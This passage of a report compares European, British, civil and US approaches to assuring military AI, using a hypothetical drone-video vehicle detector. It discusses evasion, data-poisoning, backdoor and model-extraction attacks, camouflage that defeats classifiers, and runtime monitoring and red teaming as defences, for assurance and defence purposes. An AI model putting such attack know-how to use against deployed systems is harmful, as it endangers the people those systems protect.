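The EU AI Act is binding law, but the European Defence Agency notes that it does not apply to systems sold, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the organisation involved is public or private. The Act also leaves member states' powers over national security intact. Because the exemption covers only exclusive use, if the detector's maker also sold it to a rescue service for finding stranded cars, the Act could apply to the rescue version but not to the army's. The agency's working group recognised that some systems may have to satisfy both civil and military rules, but offered only a short list of questions about this, such as how forces might use AI in peacetime.

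The white paper has no legal force. Volunteers wrote it as "food for thought" for defence ministries and industry. Ten of the sixteen named authors worked for companies, including Airbus, Thales and MBDA. That gives the engineering advice some practical weight, but these companies also have an interest in requirements they can afford to meet.

The working group found little about trustworthy AI in the agency's existing taxonomy of defence technology and proposed a fuller one with technical, operational and military aspects. The operational part includes enemy forces, terrain, weather and civilians. The list of people and organisations connected with a system includes opponents and unauthorised operators, such as hackers who gain access. The group also defined 45 properties for assessing risk, including "AI self-protection", a system's ability to prevent disclosure, reverse engineering and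 misuse.

For testing, the group recommends a technical risk assessment before the final design review, so that developers can still change the design. During acceptance trials, testers again measure the properties associated with each risk to see whether the countermeasures worked. Engineers verify the model first on the computers where they built it and then on the hardware that will run it in the field.

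The group also mapped existing standards for trustworthy AI, most of them civil. It found that these standards cover terminology and general guidance well but have several gaps for defence.

| Gap in the standards | What it would mean in practice |
|---|---|
| Most apply to every sector, and few to one in particular. | No standard defines an acceptable miss rate for military vehicles. |
| Most work covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. | The detector falls within it, but a drone that learns to fly by trial and error does not. |
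| They neglect "data frugality", the ability to train with little data. | Developers get no help when only twenty pictures of a new enemy vehicle exist. |
| They neglect "incremental qualification", the approval of frequent small updates. | Each retrained detector may have to go through the whole approval process again. |

### How the agency treats hostile action

The last of these gaps comes from having an opponent. A civil airliner's ODD stays largely fixed because regulators control its surroundings and plan changes well ahead. The European Defence Agency observes that in war an enemy may change the conditions on purpose. In its example, crews cover their anti-aircraft missile batteries with vegetation overnight, and a detector on a fighter aircraft stops recognising them. The air force has to retrain the model before the next mission, with no time to repeat the full approval process.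 The working group concludes that engineers and approving authorities still need to invent a method for this, which will have to trade safety against mission needs.

Fast retraining also makes it easier for an opponent to corrupt the training data. Enemy crews who know that the air force will collect new pictures tonight could arrange misleading scenes for its cameras, and a hurried team has less time to check labels. The group recommends more "runtime assurance", which means monitoring a system in use and taking planned action when it departs from expected behaviour. This monitoring can still miss a hidden battery that looks like a bush.

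Elsewhere in the white paper, the group treats deliberate deception as a distraction. It argues that people will always find new tricks, such as painting tanks pink, and that developers should first master basic tasks like driving across country without GPS. This makes some sense for a vehicle that cannot yet complete the journey, since nobody needs to deceive it. The argument is much weaker for a detector that already works well enough for troops to depend on it. It is also hard to reconcile with the example of the missile batteries, where cheap camouflage defeats the system in one night. Even driving without GPS may involve an opponent, because jamming is a common reason for losing the signal.

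The European Defence Agency's *Risk Assessment Guideline for AI-Based Systems Annex* (2025) gives more attention to attacks. It covers three kinds, including the "oracle" attack, in which an opponent queries a model repeatedly to copy it or to extract information about its design or training data.

| Attack | Damage | Properties to measure | Suggested countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Wrong classifications that people find hard to understand | Explainability, reliability | Monitor the model in use; train it on correctly labelled manipulated inputs; specify a threat model and build in defences. |
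| Poisoning | More wrong classifications in service | Explainability, reliability | Verify the origin of data; remove malicious samples. |
| Oracle | The enemy may be able to degrade performance at a chosen moment | Robustness, testability, transparency, resilience | Monitor the model in use; look for injected data; update more often; specify a threat model and build in defences. |

This is a useful checklist for a team that has never considered such attacks. The agency acknowledges that no single defence works against all of them and that defences can reduce ordinary performance. The annex oddly omits robustness from the properties listed for evasion, where a tester would most want to measure it, and a threat model from the countermeasures listed for poisoning. Like JSP 936, the annex sets no pass level for performance under attack and does not require a red team.

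The white paper ends by proposing much of what is missing, including a European repository of AI risks in defence, a risk management framework and an expert group to select standards. The European Defence Agency already has a network of more than 300 military test centres, but the working group recommends that it first establish which are suitable for testing AI.

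## The safety-case position: a written argument backed by evidence

A safety case sets out the reasoning behind a safety assessment in writing, with the evidence attached, so that other people can look for weak points. An ally who receives a national certificate, by contrast, learns the result of an assessment but not the reasoning behind it. UK defence contracts have long called for safety cases, and researchers have since adapted the method to machine learning.

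### Why advocates distrust checklists

A checklist works well when engineers have long experience of how a type of machine fails. A committee thinks through the dangers once, and later projects follow its list. However, *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) points out that the committee's reasoning stays unstated. An auditor can check every document that the standard requires without learning why those documents show that the machine is safe. This does little harm while new machines resemble old ones, but it matters a great deal for a mobile robot that has to predict where a cyclist will go, because the committee had simpler devices in mind, such as emergency stops.

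Numerical targets are also hard to apply to AI. Under the strictest level of the civil standard IEC 61508, a safety function may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. Adler and Klaes put the usual error rate of trained classifiers between one in ten and one in a thousand, even after developers have applied many of the known precautions. They propose that each developer argue that the chosen precautions are enough for the specific system. Dstl took a similar view in 2021, saying that developers had to argue case by case because AI had no recognised good practice to cite.

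A written argument also makes assumptions explicit. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects factory workers only if their body heat shows through their clothes. The safety case has to include that assumption, and the factory may have to restrict what workers wear. An army can't restrict what enemy soldiers wear, and they may choose clothing to hide their body heat.

British experience suggests that suppliers who are free to make their own safety argument also need guidance on what a good one should contain. When the MOD declared its software safety standard, 00-55, obsolete in April 2005, people expected the more general 00-56 to provide guidance on software. According to *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014), several attempts to write that guidance failed, suppliers kept downloading the obsolete standard, and the ministry decided to reissue it.

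### Defence Standards 00-056 and 00-055

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) is the current issue of Def Stan 00-056. It binds contractors through their contracts. The main change from the previous issue was to turn every "should" requirement into "shall", though the ministry and a contractor can still agree to tailor individual clauses.

The contractor first writes a safety management plan, then identifies hazards "from all credible causes" and tracks them in a hazard log. Each hazard leads to safety requirements and to measures that reduce the risk. The UK Ministry of Defence ranks these measures from most to least preferred: elimination of the hazard, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls, protective clothing and monitoring. Both of the detector's existing controls, the orders to patrols and the analyst's search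 of the whole frame, are administrative. The contractor would therefore have to consider engineering controls, such as a second kind of sensor, before relying on these.

The safety case draws on all this work. It must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", and its evidence must be diverse enough that one faulty trial does not invalidate the argument. The contractor must also use methods that can find counter-evidence, signs that the system may not meet its safety requirements. Only an accountable person can then judge whether the risk is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which broadly means that reducing it further would take effort or expense grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

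It is less certain that anyone outside the contractor will challenge the safety case. Contractors must give an independent safety auditor access to their information, but only "if one is appointed". The ministry may also receive just a report on the safety case, because contractors have to deliver the full version only if the contract specifically requires it.

The UK Ministry of Defence accepts in its notes that, with machine learning, engineers may be unable to trace a requirement through to the software. It asks for "alternative arguments" instead but does not describe a good one. The standard also covers only risk to life, so it applies if the detector misses a tank that then ambushes a patrol, but not if the tank just escapes.

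Def Stan 00-055 deals with programmable elements, meaning software and programmable hardware. The current edition is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021). A code of practice for munitions, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Software and Programmable Hardware* (2026), sets out its six objectives. A supplier must:

1. define safety requirements for the element;
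2. preserve their intent while breaking them into smaller requirements;
3. demonstrate that the element meets them;
4. identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour, including behaviour that arises from data;
5. match the level of confidence to the element's contribution to risk;
6. address the safety consequences of adaptive behaviour.

The supplier also proposes a civil standard to govern development. The ministry has already adopted three such standards and prefers IEC 61508. The munitions code requires a body independent of the supplier to evaluate the result, whereas 00-056 makes an auditor optional. Adler and Klaes consider IEC 61508's tables of safety measures insufficient for machine learning, so a team that followed the standard faithfully could still need a separate argument for the detector's neural network.

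### AMLAS, stage by stage

The University of York's AMLAS method helps a team build that argument. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published it in 2021 as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, and Dstl recommended it as further reading the same year. AMLAS has six stages, each with its own documents and a template for part of the argument, so teams build the safety case alongside the component. They often have to return to an earlier stage when they find a problem in a later one.

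| Stage | What the team does | For the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Safety assurance scoping | Decides which of the system's safety requirements fall on the learned component | The system must warn patrols of vehicles near their route; the network's share is to find them in the video. |
| Safety requirements | Turns that share into measurable performance and robustness requirements | Box nine in ten vehicles longer than 20 pixels, including in light haze. |
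| Data management | Sets requirements for the data and shows that the data meets them | Collect pictures from every season in the ODD, and keep a verification set away from the developers. |
| Model learning | Chooses and trains a model, tests it internally and records the reasons for each choice | Explain why the loss function penalises a missed tank more than a boxed tractor. |
| Model verification | Has independent people check the model against the safety requirements | A separate team measures the miss rate on the unseen pictures. |
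| Model deployment | Integrates the model and tests it within the whole system | Check that boxes reach the analyst in time and that the monitor hides them when a frame is too dark. |

The data stage is about whether the data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, the same four properties that MOD recommends in JSP 936. The second stage probably deserves the most scrutiny. An army wants to avoid ambushes, but a network can only meet a requirement about pictures. If the team sets the minimum vehicle size at 20 pixels and dangerous vehicles often appear smaller, the verifiers won't discover the mistake, because they check the model against that requirement.

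Engineers can overlook hostile action even earlier. AMLAS begins with safety requirements that they have already derived for the whole system. If their hazard analysis didn't consider painted roofs, the network's developers receive nothing about them from the first stage, and all six stages can still succeed.

### What SACE and UL 4600 add

Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues published SACE, a companion to AMLAS for whole autonomous systems, in 2022 as *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments*. SACE starts with the operating context and the hazardous scenarios that could arise in it. The team uses these to work out how the system can operate safely, its safety requirements and its design, and can apply AMLAS to the learned components. One of the eight stages covers operation outside the intended context. A team with a self-flying version of the drone would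 have to show how the aircraft detects that smoke has covered the farmland and what it does next, which matters in war because an opponent may have created the smoke deliberately.

UL 4600 is a US standard, first published in 2020, for autonomous products that work without human supervision, especially self-driving vehicles. It requires a safety case and provides checklists of many topics for the case to cover, as reminders for the developer, without dictating a design. It sets no pass mark for road tests. Independent assessors review the case, and the developer tracks "safety performance indicators", measurements that show whether a claim still holds in service. UL 4600 also requires a cybersecurity plan but leaves most of the technical detail to other standards.

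The detector falls outside UL 4600's main purpose because an analyst supervises it, but its owners could still use the standard's indicators. They might track the share of vehicles that the analyst has to add by hand. A sudden rise would suggest that new camouflage was hiding vehicles from the network, provided the analyst could still spot them.

### A short argument for the detector

Suppose the detector team's top claim is that *in daylight over open farmland, the risk that an unreported vehicle ambushes a patrol is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable*. The table gives five sub-claims that support it, again with invented figures.

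| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | How an opponent could attack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network boxes nine in ten military vehicles. | Results on the verification pictures | Vehicles look much as they did in those pictures. | Paint a pattern on the roofs. |
| The analyst finds four in five of the vehicles that the network misses. | Trial flights over vehicles in known positions | The analyst has time to search the whole frame. | Set out decoys that fill the screen with boxes. |
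| The training and verification data are sound. | Records of origin and labelling | Nobody planted pictures. | Add a backdoor to the training set. |
| Complete video arrives in time. | Radio trials | The link works as it did in the trials. | Jam it. |
| Patrols never treat an empty picture as a clear road. | Orders and exercise records | Commanders keep to the orders under pressure. | Leave a road clear for weeks before placing an ambush. |

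Of 100 vehicles like those in the trials, the network detects 90, the analyst finds eight of the other ten, and two go unreported. If an opponent finds a roof pattern that hides every vehicle from the network, 20 go unreported even if the analyst still finds four in five.

The argument failed even though the trial results were all true, because an opponent had both the motive and the means to make false an assumption the first sub-claim depended on.

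### Where the security claim enters

The team can repair the argument by replacing that assumption with a claim that needs evidence, such as "an opponent within our threat model cannot raise the network's miss rate above one in five". If that claim holds and the analyst performs as in the trials, at most four vehicles in 100 go unreported, and the risk owner can decide whether four is tolerable. The evidence would come from a red team given a stated amount of time and access. Dstl recommends making red teaming an integral part of testing, together with searches for backdoors and checks for weaknesses that supposedly redundant systems share. For example, a second network trained on the same pictures might fail on the same roof pattern.

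Security claims also belong beneath the sub-claims about data, the radio link and the analyst. The team should enter the attacks in the hazard log at the start, because later work on requirements and tests follows from it.

Def Stan 00-056 supports this, though its cyber clauses leave a gap. The UK Ministry of Defence requires contractors to consider cyber security where "unauthorised electronic interactions", intentional or not, might contribute to a hazard. Paint on a roof isn't an electronic interaction, so a contractor who read only the cyber clauses could leave it out. But the duty to identify hazards from all credible causes should cover it, since camouflage is a highly credible cause in war.

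A safety case can look complete even when the security claim is missing, because every claim it does make has evidence and only a reader who knows about adversarial patterns would notice the gap. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen with a robot. Penetration testers look for familiar software vulnerabilities, and a safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable. Neither group considers that a printed patch in front of the camera could trigger a dangerous manoeuvre, so both approve a robot that an opponent can use to harm the people around it.

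### The 2025 framework for the US Department of Defense

Kapusta and colleagues, who work for the department and two research organisations that support it, propose a single argument covering safety, security, performance, law and ethics. Their framework does not bind defence programmes. The argument's top claim is that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life.

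In the first phase, "prepare for assurance", developers document the mission need, the system and its foreseeable misuse. They then define the claims that stakeholders must have confidence in and write an assurance plan that covers roles, schedules, types of evidence, monitoring and how the argument will be accepted.

The second phase, "establish assurance", is a cycle in which developers plan an assessment, carry it out, fix the problems and check the fixes. The results accumulate in assurance cases, one for each claim. The phase ends when stakeholders accept the case for the top claim. During the third phase, "maintain assurance", the owners monitor the system, control its versions, investigate incidents, and reassess it at regular intervals and after major changes.

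The required documents are the system description, the claims, the assurance plan and the assurance cases. Developers can reuse existing safety and cybersecurity reports as evidence and add specialised reports, such as an assessment of attacks on the model. Kapusta and colleagues expect this to speed up approval, because separate offices now make developers repeat tests and write slightly different reports. They give no measurements of the time saved.

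The framework's definition of harm includes damage to the mission, so a tank that escapes undetected counts as harm even if nobody dies. The framework also treats adversarial threats as a cause of risk that calls for rigorous red teaming. But it sets no performance or risk levels and prescribes no test methods. By its own account, programmes need more detail before they can apply it. A weak team could complete all three phases with inadequate red teaming, much as it could under JSP 936.

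### Objections and replies

Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. She would rather have engineers try to show that it is unsafe. The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod is an example of the problem. One of these aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was already safe given its long service record.

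Defenders reply that Nimrod had a bad safety case and that a good one includes the search for failure. Def Stan 00-056 now requires methods that can find counter-evidence. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby also ask safety-case authors to record and answer "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false. For the detector, an obvious defeater would be "the enemy paints the roofs". These measures are sound in principle, but they work only if somebody with time, access and no stake in the result challenges the case, and 00-056 leaves open whether to appoint an independent auditor.

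Assessors may also disagree about whether an argument is good enough. One might find 200 trial flights compelling, while another might dismiss them because the same crew hid all the vehicles. Some researchers try to settle such disputes by calculating a confidence score for the whole argument. Graydon and Holloway reviewed these techniques in 2017 and showed that they can produce implausible results, so a score may only make the disagreement harder to see.

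Advocates of safety cases reply that checklists contain the same disagreements, but a committee has already settled them out of public view. A written argument at least lets two assessors identify the step on which they differ. That is true, but it doesn't help a supplier who needs to know, before spending money, what the customer will accept.

An early agreement on evidence would help more. Under Def Stan 00-055, the supplier and the accountable person must agree the extent and depth of the safety evidence before they sign the contract. For the detector, that agreement could set the red team's budget and the highest acceptable miss rate under attack. The UK Ministry of Defence says agreeing the evidence is one of the two requirements that projects most often overlook before contract, and warns that the evidence is then likely to be poor or missing.

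## The civil safety-engineering position: required steps set by level of risk

Civil aviation regulators publish the required steps, so suppliers know much of what the customer will accept before they start work. Engineers first work out how much harm a part's failure could do, and that determines how much design work, testing and independent checking the part needs. Railways, cars and industrial machinery follow the same principle. Standards bodies are now extending it to machine learning, although many of the new rules were still drafts or guidance in late 2026.

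### Why regulators prescribe steps

Testing alone cannot show that an airliner's software is safe enough. Regulators want any failure that would destroy the aircraft to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. If a system runs for *n* hours without failing, testers can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 3/*n* times an hour. To show that it meets the regulators' target, they would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. So authorities require developers to take steps that prevent and remove software mistakes, rather than to measure a failure rate. They require more steps where a mistake could do more harm.

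Fixed steps also help a regulator treat applicants alike. An inspector can ask two rival manufacturers for the same plans and test records, and a small firm can estimate the cost of approval before it bids. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI in a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, which recommends matching the assurance effort to the safety risk and to how heavily people rely on the system. For example, a software tool may need no approval of its own if someone independently checks all its output.

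Airliners have an excellent safety record, but pilots, maintenance crews and accident investigators contribute to it too, so the record does not show how much each required step improves safety. Adler and Klaes's objection to checklists also applies, because steps that suited older software may miss the ways a neural network fails.

### From hazard severity to required work

Suppose a manufacturer adapts the drone-video detector's network to warn airline pilots about vehicles on the runway. Its safety engineers would classify a missed vehicle by what could happen next. If pilots relied on the network alone, the aircraft could hit a fuel truck and kill many people, so the failure would be "catastrophic". If air traffic controllers still had to clear the runway and pilots still had to look, the engineers might class the failure as "major", because it would remove one layer of protection.

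The severity of a possible failure determines the development assurance level (DAL), which determines the work required. The table shows what DO-178C, the standard for conventional airborne software, requires at each level. The last column gives the limits EASA's 2024 guidance sets on machine learning. Unsupervised learning, unlike supervised learning, finds patterns in unlabeled data.

| Severity | Effect of the failure | DAL | DO-178C objectives | What tests must exercise in the code | Machine learning accepted at first |
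|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | A | 71 | Every statement and decision, and the separate effect of each condition within a decision | None |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; a few people may die | B | 69 | Every statement and decision | None |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | C | 62 | Every statement | Supervised |
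| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | D | 26 | No rule | Supervised and unsupervised |

The runway detector could therefore gain approval as an extra aid at DAL C but not as the pilots' only check. Engineers can sometimes justify a lower level for a component by adding redundancy elsewhere, but EASA forbids this for components that contain machine learning.

The code-coverage rules show why neural networks need different steps. A conventional program has many branches, and a test that never enters a branch cannot reveal a mistake in it. In a typical neural network, processing a single image runs almost every line of code, so the runway detector could pass the statement-coverage test at DAL C after one image.

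A severity rating also depends on assumptions about people. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS, a flight-control function on the 737 MAX, as major, assuming that pilots would quickly recognise and counter it. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The runway detector's rating depends on a similar assumption, that pilots will keep looking for vehicles after months of accurate warnings.

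### Learning assurance in aviation

EASA's name for the additional steps is "learning assurance". They should give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model will cope with new data. EASA sets out the process in roughly this order:

1. Engineers define the network's ODD, its safety and security requirements, and how the system will recognise input from outside the ODD.
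2. They set quality requirements for the data, including its origin, labelling, accuracy and completeness, and keep the training and test sets independent.
3. They choose a type of model, estimate how much worse it will perform on unseen data, then train it and record the results.
4. They test the trained model on unseen data. They also check how it responds to sensor noise, bad weather and input from outside the ODD.
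5. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and record the effect of each conversion.
6. They repeat the main tests on the converted model and then on the larger system.

The sequence resembles AMLAS, but the assurance level determines how strictly an applicant must meet the objectives. An objective that must be met "with independence" at some levels is optional at others. A second scale covers the AI's authority. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 can act under a person's oversight, and Level 3 acts with a person supervising remotely or not at all. Both the drone-video detector and the runway version would be Level 1.

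EASA warns that a failed test may also make the test data unsuitable for reuse. If the developers see which pictures the runway detector missed and adjust the model until it passes, its results on those pictures no longer show how it would perform on new ones. They may have to collect another test set.

The third step involves some mathematics. Let *E*<sub>in</sub> be the error rate on the training data, *E*<sub>out</sub> the expected error rate in service, and *G* an upper limit on the gap between them. Then:

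*E*<sub>out</sub> ≤ *E*<sub>in</sub> + *G*

If the runway detector misses 4% of vehicles in training and the engineers can show that the gap is at most three percentage points, they should plan for a miss rate of up to 7%. The limit *G* holds with high probability, and only if pictures in service come from the same mix of conditions as the training data.

EASA cautions that these errors are averages. Suppose one vehicle in 100 stands in deep shadow and the network misses all of these. That adds only one percentage point to the average miss rate. An enemy who discovered the weakness could park every vehicle in shadow and raise the miss rate to 100%, even though the original calculation was correct.

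If applicants cannot fully meet the objectives for learning assurance or explainability, EASA allows them to add protection around the network, such as a conventional monitor that checks the network's output and can switch to a traditional backup. Applicants cannot use such protection to make up for gaps in the safety or security assessment.

### The status of the aviation rules in late 2026

Issue 02 of EASA's AI Concept Paper, published in 2024, appears to be the latest final edition. It is not binding, but EASA may apply parts of it to a particular certification project. EASA published a proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the proposal adds Level 3 AI, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules and knowledge).

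Binding rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. In *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale article on the proposal, EASA says the proposal would initially limit how critical an AI system's function could be. It would also ban safety-related systems from learning while in operation, so developers would retrain them offline and release each update through a controlled process. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reported that a second notice, due in 2026, would add the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

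The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work. Taken literally, this would exclude most neural networks, because nobody can fully trace how they reach an answer. EASA holds that partial explanations, limits on use and outside monitoring can be enough at the lower assurance levels.

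Engineers also need a standard for meeting these objectives. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write one, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The committee's first report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), outlined what a standard for machine learning in aircraft and ground systems would need. In the planned process, which is close to EASA's, engineers assign requirements to the machine-learning part, manage its data, and design and verify the model. Other teams then implement the model under existing software and hardware standards.

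EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September that year. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) then aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, while a EUROCAE work list gave the date as 31 December 2026. The standard appears to have still been a draft late in the year.

EASA expects industry standards and research projects to supply many of the methods that its guidance leaves open. Until they do, applicants have to agree on some methods with the agency project by project, much as a supplier would when presenting a safety case. This weakens the claim that regulators can check every applicant in the same way.

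### Road vehicles and general industry

Carmakers use separate safety standards for faulty systems and inadequate ones. ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed chip or a software bug. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers systems that work as designed but cannot handle a situation, such as a camera that fails to detect a pedestrian in low sun.

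ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI. It is a publicly available specification, which the International Organization for Standardization can issue faster than a full standard. Its table of contents lists general requirements for conformity and a section on applying ISO 26262 to AI (ISO, 2024). The specification also calls for an assurance argument, so a carmaker that follows its steps still has to explain why the result is safe.

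| Document | Data | Performance limits | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448:2022 | Test scenarios should represent the conditions of use. | Find the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, set acceptance criteria, and search for hazards nobody has yet identified. | Watch for new hazards after sale and act on them. |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Specify, build, check and maintain data sets through a defined life cycle. | Derive safety requirements for the AI and analyse where its output may be inadequate. | Plan measures in operation, including how to assess a retrained model. |

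In other industries the parent standard is IEC 61508, which has four safety integrity levels. Its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at the three highest levels. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) is more permissive. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I can meet existing safety standards, Class II needs additional measures, and Class III cannot yet be shown to be safe enough even with those measures.

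TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives advice on problems such as changing data and unreliable performance but sets no requirements. The planned TS 22440 series will succeed it. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 2 will provide guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. The series does not appear to have been published, and DIN's page still listed Part 1 as a project.

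### Why deliberate attack has its own standards

Safety engineers can often estimate how frequently a part will break, but past rates don't predict attacks well because attackers can adapt. Security engineers therefore assess how difficult an attack would be and how much damage it would do. They may also need to fix a newly discovered weakness within days, whereas the safety approval process favours a fixed design.

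In aviation, the main security standard is DO-326A, known in Europe as ED-202A. It deals with what EASA calls "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction" with aircraft systems. The standard's definition includes malicious software and forged data but excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming. For airborne AI, EASA applies its existing guidance on security risk, AMC 20-42, but wants it "contextualised to take into account the peculiarities of the AI/ML techniques".

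To meet the three objectives that follow from this clause, applicants must identify AI-specific security risks that could affect safety, document how they will reduce them, and verify that the measures work. EASA suggests considering evasion, data poisoning and oracle attacks. The agency acknowledges that no commonly recognised protection works in every case, and that protection for AI systems may weaken faster than protection for standard aviation technology. It therefore wants systems to fail safely when someone attacks them in an unforeseen way.

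ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, requires carmakers to identify what an attacker could damage, trace possible routes of attack and rate how feasible each one is. It takes its injury scale from ISO 26262, which requires safety and cybersecurity teams to communicate. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope. The TS 22440 series will offer only what BSI calls "general considerations on how security threats can affect safety of an AI system".

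These standards can leave a printed pattern on a lorry's roof uncovered, much like the printed patch in Kapusta and colleagues' robot example. The safety team may leave the pattern out of its analysis because somebody put it there deliberately, and the security team finds no intrusion because the camera received a genuine picture through its normal lens.

EASA's guidance only partly closes this gap by naming evasion. It describes evasion as the use of "small perturbations", but a bright patch on a roof is not a small perturbation. Its suggested robustness tests for the trained model include "adversarial" cases, which it defines as any cases outside the requirements that may affect expected behaviour. Because the guidance sets no attack budget, a team could satisfy this with a few unusual images. For the converted model, which is the version that flies, the guidance lists tests for bad weather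 and input from outside the ODD, but not for adversarial cases.

An attacker who can create a dangerous situation at will can also invalidate a hazard rating that was lowered because the situation is rare. ISO 26262 bases the rating on severity, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver can regain control. A hazard that would probably kill someone and that the driver could not control is rated D, the strictest, if the situation arises on almost every journey. The rating falls to A, the least strict, if most drivers meet the situation less than once a year.

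### What carries over to military use

Much of civil safety engineering transfers easily to military use. An army can record where its images came from, keep test data away from developers and retest a network after converting it for a field computer. JSP 936 already requires or recommends many of these steps. The civil approach would add a fixed rule that the harm a failure could do determines which independent checks a system must pass, so a project team could not skip them to meet a deadline.

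The civil limits on use are harder to copy. If the drone-video detector misses a tank, the tank could kill several soldiers, which might put the failure in a class where EASA currently accepts no machine learning. An airline can manage without the runway detector while the technology improves, but a patrol without the drone-video detector may face a greater risk of ambush, so a ban could lead to more deaths.

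Civil rules also depend on future operating conditions resembling past ones. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year under broadly similar conditions, and crews and mechanics report many of the faults they find. EASA relies on such records to check whether the original design assumptions still hold. An army may have only a few weeks of combat data, and the enemy may have changed its camouflage since the data was gathered.

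Independent oversight is possible in defence but less common than in civil industry. A defence ministry is often the customer, the user and the approving authority. In civil aviation, EASA does not operate the aircraft it certifies and can refuse an application. Other civil industries may have a further layer of oversight. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a European report on checking AI against standards, describes accreditation bodies that assess whether testing laboratories and certifiers are competent.

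The UK partly separated these roles in 2010, when it created the Military Aviation Authority after the Nimrod inquiry. Because the Authority regulates air safety, it would consider whether the drone might crash into a village, but would not ordinarily assess whether the network on the ground can find tanks.

Armed forces are also unlikely to accept the civil timetable. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects to approve no Level 2 AI before 2035, whereas NATO members want new technology in service within 24 months. An army could still follow EASA's planned order. It could first use the detector to survey its own training grounds, where a missed vehicle does little harm and somebody knows where every vehicle is. It would send the detector on patrol only after comparing its boxes with those positions.

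## The US defence position: testing under operational conditions

A trial over training grounds would measure how many vehicles the detector finds. The US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, wants to know whether a unit with the detector can complete its mission while an enemy tries to stop it. Its testers therefore assess the network, the drone, the radio link and the analyst together. They aim to start testing during development and continue after the system enters service.

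### The case for testing the whole unit

Laboratory scores can mislead even when testers measure them properly. Two common scores are recall, the share of real military vehicles that the network boxes, and precision, the share of its boxes that contain one. If *TP* is the number of correct boxes, *FP* the number of false boxes and *FN* the number of missed vehicles, then:

recall = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*)

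precision = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*)

Suppose the detector boxes 90% of military vehicles and wrongly boxes 5% of civilian ones. The table compares its results on a balanced laboratory set with its results from a week over a farming district, where military vehicles are rare.

| | Laboratory set | A week over farmland |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 1,000 | 20 |
| Civilian vehicles | 1,000 | 2,000 |
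| Correct boxes | 900 | 18 |
| False boxes | 50 | 100 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 95% | 15% |

Both columns describe the same network, but over farmland the analyst sees more than five false boxes for every real one and may start to ignore the boxes. Finding out whether patrols end up safer requires a trial with realistic traffic and a working analyst.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives a similar example. If a contract for a chemical-agent detector rewards only the detection of attacks, training will penalise missed attacks heavily, and false alarms may become so frequent that troops can't use the detector. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance.

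Trial results also depend on who operates the system. The army's best analyst might cope with a screen full of decoys that would overwhelm a tired one. The February 2025 guidebook relays advice to assess training with representative troops rather than engineers, contractors or "golden" crews.

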